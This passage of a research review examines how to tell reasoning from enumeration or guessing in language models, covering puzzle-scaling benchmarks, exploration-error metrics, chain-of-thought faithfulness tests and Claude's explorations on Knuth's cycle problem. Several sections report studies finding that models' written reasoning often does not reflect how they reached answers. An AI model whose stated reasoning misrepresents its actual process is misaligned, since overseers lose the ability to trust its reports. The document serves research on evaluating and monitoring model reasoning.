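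But accuracy can fall with size for several reasons. *PRIME* (2026) found that models lost about 2.7% of their accuracy on the queens puzzle for each row added to the board. The paper takes this smooth decline as a sign of genuine reasoning about constraints, because memorised solutions should fail more abruptly. That inference is weak, because recall of memorised solutions could also decline gradually if larger boards are rarer in the training data, and the paper itself suggests that uneven training data may explain one model's peaks at eight and ten queens. Occasional errors in execution would also produce a smooth decline. A model that executes each step of a perfect method with 99.9% accuracy completes 255 steps without error 77% of the time and 1,023 steps 36% of the time.

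Transfer tests change the names or the size of a problem but keep its structure. They are good at exposing memorised answers, but a model that has memorised a *method* can pass them easily. Renaming can also stop a model from using knowledge that would legitimately help. In Park, Kim and colleagues' *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4.1 reached its goal in 45% of runs when the tasks were labelled as steps in cooking pasta and in 15% when the labels were meaningless. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 25% with both sets of labels. GPT-4.1's drop doesn't show that it had memorised the answers, because it could reasonably have used general knowledge of cooking pasta to guess the next step.

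The most specific test compares a model's choices with those of a known algorithm, item by item. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for agents moving through a grid, using the path-finding algorithm A\* as the reference. Agreement is informative only where rival methods would give different answers. In the n-queens puzzle on a six-by-six board, a backtracking solver that tries columns from left to right and the general construction both give the solution with queens in columns 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5. On a ten-by-ten board, the solver's first solution starts in column 1 and the construction's starts in column 2, so the answer distinguishes them. Errors are often the best evidence, because a model that imitates a simple algorithm should fail where the algorithm fails.

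### Effort that falls as the problem grows

Petty, Hu and colleagues tracked accuracy, effort and strategy together in *RELIC*, published in July 2026. They gave models an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. In a small example, the rules replace S with A B, A with C D, and B with E F, then replace C, D, E and F with the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar can produce only "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the answer for "t51 t43 t66 t72" is no. The test used 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, as S with A B does, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

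This task is useful because computer scientists know how the work should grow with the size of the problem. Standard parsing methods take time proportional to *G*ℓ³, where *G* is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so a string twice as long takes eight times the work. A model that works through a sound general method in writing should therefore produce far more text for longer strings.

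In the eight models that Petty and colleagues tested in the spring of 2025, token use peaked on short strings, at around a tenth of the limit, and then declined. Accuracy fell most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model, and was close to chance on the largest grammars. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 70.4% overall on a test where guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%.

GPT-5 sorted the responses of the three GPT-4.1 models, whose written reasoning was visible, into attempts to apply the rules and guesses from superficial features. The share of rule-based attempts peaked at about the same string length as token use, then dropped. In one response, the model correctly rejected a string on the grounds that it lacked a certain symbol, but the grammar didn't contain that symbol. Scoring only the yes-or-no answer gives such a response the same credit as a proof.

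The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini was hidden, but their token use followed the same curve, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing. A model that writes less as the required work grows can't be carrying out the full parse in its text. It might have found a valid shortcut, such as spotting a symbol that no rule produces, but then its accuracy shouldn't have dropped. Whether the models guessed instead is less certain, because token counts alone can't identify a strategy. Petty and colleagues also warn that GPT-5's classifications may have been too generous, since it counted attempts as rule-based even if they contained mistakes. A model may also succeed on a new grammar by applying a parsing method it learned in training, which is useful reasoning but not the discovery of a method.

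### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

A year earlier, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had reported a similar decline in effort on four puzzles, which started a long argument about what such a decline means. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping, which swaps two rows of pieces, and Blocks World, which rearranges stacks.

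Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended thinking, and also tested o3-mini. On small puzzles, the models did as well or better without extended thinking. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then began to use fewer near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though they were well below the token limit. When the prompt included the algorithm, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it, on both Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

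Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, raised three objections:

- A full list of moves for 13 disks doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens, at ten tokens per move, and some models stopped early because the list would be too long.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat for three, yet the benchmark counted those cases as failures.
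- Several models wrote a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens.

The objection about River Crossing is right, and the revised Apple paper drops those cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The objection about length explains much less. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list of moves is far below the limit. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move on eight disks typically comes around move 40 of 255. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's sampling, it collapsed one disk sooner. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncated answers in its own Hanoi tests. The recursive solution to Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so writing that program shows that a model can produce a general solution, but not that it worked the solution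 out.

The more serious problem is that Hanoi hardly tests search. As Lawsen notes, a simple rule determines each move, so a long solution mostly tests whether a model can follow the rule without a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplied such a rule and relabelled the disks at random to exclude memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, which the paper attributes to small errors that accumulate. But the error rate doesn't seem to be constant. At a constant rate, a first mistake around move 40 implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move, and a model would then complete the 31 moves for five disks only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, so its error rate probably rose with the number of disks. *LEAD* (2026) is better designed to find out why. It gives the model the best strategy and asks for the position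 after every move, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still struggled from about eight disks when asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length couldn't be the obstacle. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

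On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. In a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. This moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without any search. When the boat holds only three, few sequences work and the solver has to find one. Size is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs, and Shojaee and colleagues' comparison of sizes can't by itself show that reasoning has failed.

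Later models get further but show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro handled most of them up to the fifth or sixth level, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did nearly as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models typically broke down between the first and third levels on the harder kinds. The models got furthest on Hanoi. They failed sooner on satisfiability, graph colouring and Checker Jumping, which offer more choices or more constraints. Models released since then have probably moved these limits.

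Letting models run code has a much larger effect. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models, Sol and Opus, solved 10 and 6 of 10 shallow circuit problems without tools, but only 3 of 100 each at a depth of 127. When the models could write and run programs, accuracy on deep problems rose in one case from 1% to at least 88%. A collapse without tools is therefore weak evidence about what a model can solve in practice. But a successful program may itself enumerate candidates, so telling reasoning from enumeration then requires examining the program rather than the model's text.

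### How far learned guessing goes

A very small model can solve most Sudoku puzzles by combining simple deductions with good guesses. Giannoulis and colleagues trained a 42-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on only the most basic deductions, such as filling a cell that has one possible digit left. When these run out, the model guesses a digit, continues with the deductions and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. It solved 98.9% of random puzzles. An earlier model of the same design, which had learned seven human strategies but never to guess, solved 67% of a comparable set. The five general-purpose models they tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, solved none, though all five are now old.

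A second version solved even more puzzles, 99.8%, with only one guess per attempt. If the basic deductions couldn't finish the puzzle after that guess, it started again with no memory of the guess. This works because almost every random Sudoku has at least one cell, called a backdoor, whose correct digit lets the basic deductions complete the grid.

If the model gives backdoor guesses a total probability *P*, it needs 1/*P* guesses on average to find one. Giannoulis and colleagues trained the model to minimise this number directly, and the median fell to 1.5. Filling in the correct digit of a random empty cell would take a median of 2.3 guesses, because many correct digits are not backdoors. The model had therefore learned to pick useful guesses, and the full solution alone doesn't show which guesses those are.

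On the scale from enumeration to construction, the deductions count as pruning and the choice of guess counts as heuristic search. The second version gains nothing from the record of failures. Giannoulis and colleagues suggest that the second version beat the first because it trained only on successful paths, while training on wrong guesses made the first version produce more of them. The second version could also restart and sample again, so extra attempts may explain part of its lead.

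This model would look like an excellent reasoner on the simplest test, because it is highly accurate and makes very few guesses, but not on a transfer test. It writes each move as a three-digit number for row, column and digit, so it can't express a move on a 16-by-16 grid. Giannoulis and colleagues also acknowledge that search with backtracking soon becomes impractical as problems grow. They also got 99% on a type of satisfiability problem, but they trained for that problem separately.

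### Counting wasted moves

Sudoku guesses are easy to count, but the purpose of a move is less obvious when an agent is exploring an unknown place. Park and colleagues measured wasted effort using only the agent's moves, not the model's reasoning. Their agents walk through a grid and discover a cell's contents only by entering it. The grid contains tasks, some of which the agent can complete only after others. If no known task is ready, the agent has to explore. If the final task is ready, it has to exploit what it knows and walk there. If other tasks are ready and parts of the map are unseen, exploring and exploiting are both reasonable.

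A step is an error if it takes the agent no nearer to any useful cell. That rule alone is too lenient, because with useful cells on all sides an agent could wander for ever and always be approaching one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a second score, which starts again whenever the agent makes progress:

*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*.

Here *c* counts closed loops in the agent's path, *e* counts each use of the same connection after the second, and *n* counts each visit to the same cell after the second. If there are several useful cells, a step that raises *S* is also an error. Walking down a corridor and back does not raise *S*, but going down it a third time does.

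Across 13 models, the exploration error predicted success very closely (R² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale), while the exploitation error hardly predicted it at all (R² = 0.006). Part of the first correlation is built into the task, since an agent that never finds the goal can't reach it. The measure was more informative when models had equal success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of its runs Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to known targets, while Claude tended to go straight to them through cells it had already visited.

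An agent can make few exploration errors without reasoning. A program that always walks to the nearest unseen cell, and heads for the goal once it is ready, would make none, even though it only enumerates the map. The measure detects waste that no sensible method would produce. Park and colleagues add that error rates aren't strictly comparable between models, because each agent's path determines which situations it faces.

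The same experiment shows that some of the waste came from models losing track of their progress. When the prompt listed the explored cells, the unexplored cells and the state of each task, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 52% to 89%. Just telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its rate to 80%.

When agents search for the best of many options, simple programs are still hard to beat. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models did worse than basic explore-and-exploit strategies on every task. A small Qwen model, for example, often settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining tries near it. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested five models in a simulated laboratory where every measurement is noisy and a high reading may be luck. On an artificial set of candidates, all five made a worse final choice than a basic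 script. One trusted single readings too much, while others kept re-testing old candidates because they ran short of new ones worth trying. Giving the models a running summary of past readings changed the amount of re-testing by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing and, on real protein data, helped two of the models choose much better.

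## Does the written chain of thought show which one the model did?

In a chain of thought, the model writes out its steps in plain language, which seems to make the text better evidence than answers and counts. Reading it as a record of the model's procedure still assumes that it describes inference rather than trial and error, and that the model's answer depended on it. Either assumption can hold without the other, so they need separate tests.

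### One trace with three possible histories

Suppose a model has to find the whole number from 1 to 20 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It writes:

1. A number that leaves 2 when divided by 5 ends in 2 or 7.
2. A number that leaves 1 when divided by 4 is odd, so this one ends in 7.
3. 7 leaves 3 when divided by 4, so it fails.
4. 17 leaves 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is 17.

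This text describes pruning followed by a short search. Steps 1 and 2 rule out 18 of the 20 candidates, and steps 3 and 4 test the other two.

The model may have done that. It may also have arrived at 17 before writing anything, through recall or computation inside the network, and then written a derivation to go with it. Or it may have guessed. Suppose that in each fresh attempt the model picks a last digit at random, gives a plausible reason for it, and tests the two numbers that end in that digit. It will pick 7 in about one attempt in ten. If a verifier rejects the other attempts, the remaining text reads like a deduction, although the model was guessing. The answer still depended on the text in this case, because the model tested 17 only after writing down the 7.

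### Labelling behaviours

One approach to the first assumption is to sort reasoning into types. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five behaviours: calculation, enumeration, simulation (following a process step by step), fact retrieval, and diagnosis (finding and explaining an error). The paper applies these labels to test problems and to features inside the model, but not to the sentences of a chain of thought.

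The researchers built the test by writing a few model problems for each behaviour, searching public datasets for similar ones, and checking by hand that each problem required a single skill. Each label therefore shows which skill they expected the problem to need. One "enumeration" problem asks how many states of eight spin-½ particles have a total spin projection of +1. A model could list all 256 states, but it could also work out that five spins must point up and three down, then use a standard formula to get the answer, 56. These problems are scored only on the final answer, so a model can get full marks for enumeration without enumerating anything.

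Diagnosis problems contain a worked solution with a planted error, and the model has to both answer correctly and explicitly check itself. The rubric lists phrases such as "wait" and "let's recheck" as signs of diagnosis, but a model can write these without finding an error.

Bai and colleagues produced the internal labels using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features that each respond to certain kinds of text. Software wrote a description of each feature, and a language model scored how well the description matched each behaviour. A feature that responds to text about listing cases may not help the model list them. Bai and colleagues ran further statistical checks on the labels and still call the method "non-definitive".

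### Checking a search line by line

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, made models write every step of their traces in a fixed format so that a program could check it against the rules of the task. They call a search systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution, and visits only states that help to find a solution or rule out a dead end.

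The models broke these conditions in many ways. They skipped branches, backed up to the wrong place, worked from outdated information, and drew conclusions that contradicted their own traces. In a game where the goal is to make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13, one trace kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19. Another repeated the same loop 90 times until the model ran out of tokens. When the task was to list every distinct ordering of some items, all six models, including the now old o3 from OpenAI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, listed a smaller share of them as the number of orderings grew.

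Lu and colleagues also show why small problems can hide this. Suppose a tree has *m* solutions at depth *d*, and at each decision the solver keeps the branch it needs for a given solution with probability *q*. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, success is practically certain at depth 5, but the chance falls to 77% at depth 20 and 15% at depth 40. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although missing one branch can mean missing several of them.

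An audit of this kind checks whether a search was orderly, which doesn't show whether the model inferred or enumerated. A program that tried every possible expression in the 24 game exactly once would count as systematic, even though it enumerated blindly. The audit also covers only written steps, so it may count a branch that the model silently ruled out as an omission.

### Training models to write out a search

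A model may also write out a search because it was trained on text that looks like one. *Stream of Search* (Gandhi et al., 2024) trained language models on transcripts of standard search algorithms, including the wrong turns. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis et al., 2025) compared two small models to study when this helps. One was trained on transcripts of depth-first searches and backtracked in its text. The other was trained only on correct solutions and made many separate attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

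With equal compute, separate attempts did better than written backtracking on CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles. The quality of the training transcripts partly explains the difference. The algorithm that produced them solved about 98% of the Sudokus but only 57% of the CountDown puzzles, and the CountDown model also learned its inefficient habits. Qin and colleagues also point to the depth of the search, since a Sudoku with 60 empty cells needs far more decisions than a game with four numbers. Long transcripts also take more compute, because the model processes all the earlier text again for each new token.

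When they left one intermediate step out of the CountDown transcripts, the backtracking model caught up with the model trained on solutions, which suggests that it could do this step without writing it down. After reinforcement learning, the original backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, more than the algorithm it had learned from, by searching differently. A model can therefore start by imitating a written search and later develop its own strategy. These models had only 17 to 38 million parameters in the main experiments and were trained on a single game, so the balance between the two methods may differ in large general models.

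### Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

To test the second assumption, that the answer depended on the text, researchers have to intervene. They edit the chain, give it back to the model with the question, and ask for an answer. The table shows four such edits for the remainder problem.

| Edit | Answer if the model relies on the text | Answer if it ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
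| Delete step 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Keep only step 1 | 2, 7, 12 or 17 | 17 |
| Shuffle the steps | 17 | 17 |
| Change step 4 to "12 leaves 1, so the answer is 12" | 12 | 17 |

Deleting step 2 changes nothing, because step 4 still identifies 17. Only the planted error reliably separates the two cases, but it can also mislead. A model that reads the altered step carefully will notice that 12 leaves no remainder when divided by 4 and will answer 17, the same answer as a model that ignored the step.

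Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the first three edits to 16 models. They define *necessity* as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* as the share of steps that produce the original answer on their own. They expect a model that relies on its chain of thought to have high necessity and low sufficiency. The table shows results for five of the models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on school mathematics.

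| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes a model use its steps. Their numbers are less solid than this suggests. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched only 1.6% of the time. A likely explanation is that the software could not read an answer in many of its replies. If unreadable replies also counted as changed answers, they would have inflated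 its necessity. A similar problem affected the method earlier on a news-sorting task, where correcting the software that extracts answers cut Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

The same doubt affects a third category, "scaffolding", in which writing steps raises accuracy although no single step matters. Kimi is the main example. It scored 96% in mathematics when it wrote steps and 2% when it answered directly. But its direct answers on the reviews also scored only 3%, and a model that merely couldn't judge reviews would have scored about 50%.

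The conclusion about reinforcement learning also has weaknesses. Basu and Chakraborty classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training based on its behavior in their tests, because its developer has not disclosed how it was trained. They also cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on correct answers made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful.

Low necessity is easier to believe, but it doesn't show that the written steps were "decorative". Every probe repeated the question, so the model may have used the steps the first time and worked out the answer again when one was missing. One review, for example, reads "very, very slow", which a model hardly needs its earlier steps to recognize as negative.

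### Can redundancy hide a step that the model used?

If a chain reaches its answer by two independent routes and the model relies on both, deleting any one step breaks only one route. The other route still produces the same answer, so each step's measured necessity is zero.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out with a bound. They argue that with *k* independent routes, removing a step can disrupt at most one route in *k*, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But if necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1/necessity, so the bound allows at most 1,000 routes here and is consistent with only two.

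A better test breaks the other routes first. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter the numbers in a step and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, which gives a change *N*, and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, which gives a change *S*. The step's score is

(|*N*| + |*S*|) / 2.

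Suppose a model finishes a calculation and then checks it. If the calculation is intact, spoiling the check might lower the probability of the answer only from 99% to 98%. If the calculation is spoiled, an intact check might raise the probability from 10% to 70%. The score averages the two changes, (0.01 + 0.60)/2, or about 0.3, whereas the check would have looked unnecessary in a deletion test.

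Many steps have almost no effect even on this measure. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influential and low-scoring steps alternated within the same chain, and some of the low-scoring ones were self-checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So these models use part of what they write, but a reader can't tell which part from the wording alone.

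The test probably misses some useful steps because the researchers make the model answer immediately after each step, much as Wolf and colleagues did when they cut chains short. A step that sets up a good plan may have no effect on an answer that is still ten steps away. Later steps did score higher on average, which fits this explanation. A step also scores low if the model spots the altered number and corrects it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not capture every causal path, so their percentages are better read as upper estimates of how much of the text has no effect on the answer.

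### Traces that help without being true

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling chain-of-thought text reasoning. They point out that training like DeepSeek-R1's rewards correct final answers but does not constrain the steps before them. The text may improve the answer because it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, whether or not it makes sense to a reader. They see no reason to assume that a model that writes "aha" has just realised something.

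Their best evidence is an experiment by the same group. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some learned only from mazes and correct paths. Others also saw a trace of an A\* search before each path, listing every cell the algorithm considered. For a third set, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze came with a real search of a different maze. A program checked every trace the models wrote against the rules of A\*.

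| Text before the path in training | Correct paths, familiar type of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, cave-like maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| The right search | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Another maze's search | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

Training on irrelevant searches worked as well as training on the right ones. In a second set of models, trained on mazes with loops, irrelevant searches worked much better, producing 89.1% correct paths against 56.2%. Reinforcement learning raised correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1% in the loop-trained model that had learned from the right searches, but the share with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

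A trace from one of the swapped models looks like a methodical search, but the search it describes could not have produced the path. The experiment shows that such text can improve answers without recording how the model found them. Results from mixing swapped and unswapped data support this conclusion. A small share of swapped searches lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%, so a consistent format seems to matter more to these models than true content.

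Models trained on irrelevant searches can do without meaningful text, but that doesn't show that models trained on the right searches did without it. On mazes like those in training, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on the right searches came with a fully valid trace. A single illegal entry makes a trace invalid, even if the trace is thousands of tokens long. That model had apparently learned to carry out the search, at least on mazes like these. A similar model, trained on a tenth as many mazes, did worse when a maze needed a longer search than any in its training. On mazes that needed the longest searches, it solved only 16.2%, and 51.8% of those correct paths came with a valid trace, compared with 87.9% on mazes with searches of familiar length.

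A second reply is that these models were trained only on mazes, whereas a large language model has learned what sentences mean from an enormous amount of text. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter language model on the same data. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because a model fine-tuned on irrelevant traces learns to ignore them. More important counterevidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested reasoning models as their developers had trained them and found that altering certain steps does change the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that the text need not have a meaning that people can interpret.

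Their experiment also makes it harder to draw conclusions from the length of a chain. On mazes like those in training, the length of the model's trace correlated almost perfectly with the work A\* needed (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on an unfamiliar type of maze the correlation was 0.02. How much a model writes can therefore reflect how familiar a problem is rather than how much work it needs, which complicates tests that compare effort with problem size.

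### Looking inside the model

Since the text may not record the computation, researchers can try to observe it directly. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal activity during high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and took the average difference as a direction. Adding this direction to the activity during a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should make the model rely on it less. In cases where a 7-billion-parameter model had correctly ignored a planted error, adding the direction made it follow the error 55% of the time on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size.

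The effect of the reverse intervention was less specific to the direction. For a Nemotron model, subtracting the direction rescued 91% of answers on one benchmark, but a random change rescued 77%. These results are also from whichever layer worked best. Still, the first result shows that whether a model uses a step it has written can depend on an internal difference that does not appear in the text. When models had written a correct self-check but still answered wrongly, adding the direction corrected up to about half of the answers.

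According to Basu and Chakraborty, Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) could read a model's decision from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. We would expect this if the model in the remainder problem reached its answer before writing the derivation. But an early preference may change, and the model could have used inference to reach a decision before writing anything.

Basu and Chakraborty's own probe of a 1.5-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence. On 15 problems, the model's preferred answer settled by layer 7 of 28, which they take as a sign that it commits early. But the model runs all 28 layers again for every token. If the probe reads the token where the answer appears, even the first layer runs after the whole chain of thought has been written, so the result can't show that the answer came before the reasoning.

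Another test compared how models attend to real chains of thought and to chains with the sentences shuffled. In mathematics, a 0.6-billion-parameter model showed no difference, which suggested that it ignored the content, yet deleting a step changed its answer 55% of the time. Internal measurements and edits to the text can therefore give conflicting results for the same model.

A model can also search without writing any text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through a series of internal states and writes nothing until it answers a multiple-choice question. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one option for at least three steps, then switched to another and stayed with it. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was moving away from a superficial match.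 The paper calls this directed error correction, but only 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. Readers can't tell whether a model like this tried and rejected other candidates from their absence in its written output.

### Rerunning the remainder problem

None of these methods alone would show how the model reached the answer 17. A labeller would probably mark the trace as deduction with a little calculation, and a line-by-line audit would find nothing wrong. If the model followed a planted error in step 4, that would rule out the possibility that the derivation was added for show. It would not rule out a random guess at the last digit, because a guesser's answer also depends on the text.

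Having the model rewrite the trace many times would reveal the guess. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 method that Basu and Chakraborty describe, uses 100 reruns to estimate the importance of individual sentences. Here, the experimenter would start each rerun after step 1 and count how often step 2 settles on 7. A model that infers the digit should write 7 nearly every time, and should switch to the right digit when the remainders in the question change. A model that picks digits at random should write 7 about once in ten reruns and give equally confident reasons for the other digits. The experimenter needs all the reruns, including the failures, because a published trace that a verifier has already selected contains only the successful guess.

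## What did thirty-one recorded explorations contribute to solving Knuth's problem?

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved half of an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The model took about an hour and made 31 attempts, which it called explorations and recorded in a file. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) quotes enough of that record to show which earlier attempts the successful one drew on, but it is harder to tell whether the model needed them.

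### Three cycles on a grid that wraps around

Knuth's problem concerns a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points, each labelled with three coordinates, *i*, *j* and *k*, that run from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, or returns it to 0 if it has reached *m* − 1. For *m* = 3, the arrows from 012 lead to 112, 022 and 010. The task is to find a rule that, for every *m* above 2, divides all the arrows among three cycles that each visit every point once.

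Knuth had solved *m* = 3, and a friend, Filip Stappers, had found solutions for every size from 4 to 16, so solutions very probably existed for all larger sizes too. But neither had found a general rule. A program can check a proposed rule on any one grid by following the three cycles, but such checks can't prove that the rule always works.

The three cycles must leave each point by different arrows, which they can do in six ways. The smallest grid has 27 points and therefore 6²⁷ possible assignments, about 10²¹. Knuth counts 4,554 valid decompositions. Each corresponds to six assignments, because the cycles can be numbered in any order, so about one in 37 quadrillion random assignments is valid.

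Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words and told it to write up every exploration before starting the next.

### From formulas to layers

The table places the main explorations on the scale from enumeration to construction.

| Exploration | What Claude tried | Result | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear and simple quadratic formulas | None worked | Enumeration, simplest first |
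| 2 | Depth-first search through 6²⁷ assignments | Too slow | Enumeration |
| 3–5 | Build one cycle by hand, then split the remaining arrows | Failed | Construction |
| 15 | Describe the grid in layers | New coordinates | Closest to pruning |
| 18 | Backtracking for *m* = 3 | Solution in 0.1 seconds | Pruning |
| 20 | Simulated annealing | Solutions for single grids | Heuristic search |
| 21 | A two-dimensional pattern in most layers | Promising for odd *m* only | Construction |
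| 22–25 | More simulated annealing | No general rule | Heuristic search |
| 27 | One cycle and two rotated copies of it | Near miss | Construction |
| 29 | Proof that many such schemes are impossible | Approach abandoned | Pruning |
| 30–31 | Reread a solution from exploration 20 | Rule for odd *m* | Construction |

The first exploration assumed that a single function of the coordinates decides all three cycles. There are only 27 linear formulas of the kind Claude tried, so the test was quick. Explorations 3 to 5 used a path that visits every point of a flat *m* × *m* grid by taking *m* − 1 steps in one direction and one in the other, *m* times over. Claude called this path a serpentine and extended it to three dimensions, where Knuth recognised a classical sequence, the modular Gray code. But Claude couldn't split the remaining arrows into two more cycles.

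Exploration 15 used the fact that every arrow raises *i* + *j* + *k* by 1. If *s* is the remainder of that sum after division by *m*, every arrow leads from layer *s* to the next one. Claude replaced the coordinate *k* with *s*. Each arrow then raises *i*, raises *j*, or leaves both unchanged, and a cycle returns to layer 0 every *m* steps. To check that a cycle covers the grid, one only has to follow these returns through the *m*² points of layer 0. For *m* = 101, that is 10,201 points instead of 1,030,301. This step is closest to pruning because the layer structure holds for all candidates at once, although the new coordinates eliminate none by themselves.

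Three explorations later, backtracking solved the smallest grid in 10,932 steps, although the search in exploration 2 had stopped without solving it. Knuth's excerpts don't show how much of the improvement came from the layers and how much from better code.

Simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, found solutions for particular grids but no pattern. After exploration 25, Claude wrote, "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math." The judgement was sensible, though not a deduction, and it turned out to be partly wrong because the general rule came from a solution that annealing had already found.

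Exploration 29 contains the clearest inference from a failure. In exploration 27, Claude had taken one serpentine cycle and made two more by rotating the roles of the coordinates. Each cycle visited every point for all sizes from 3 to 9, but the cycles overlapped, using the same arrow at 3(*m* − 1) points, or 24 of the 729 points for *m* = 9. Claude proved that a class of repairs could not work, rather than trying them one by one, and concluded that it had to give up the rotational symmetry. The rule it found two explorations later doesn't have that symmetry.

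### A rule from an old solution

At exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate, which was *j* in layer 0 and *i* in layers 1 and 2. The three layers suggest that this solution was for *m* = 3, although the one that Knuth describes from exploration 20 is for *m* = 4. In exploration 31, Claude turned the observation into a program for any odd *m*. The table shows which coordinate each cycle raises under the rule.

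| Layer | Condition | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | *j* = *m* − 1 | *i* | *j* | *k* |
| *s* = 0 | Any other *j* | *k* | *j* | *i* |
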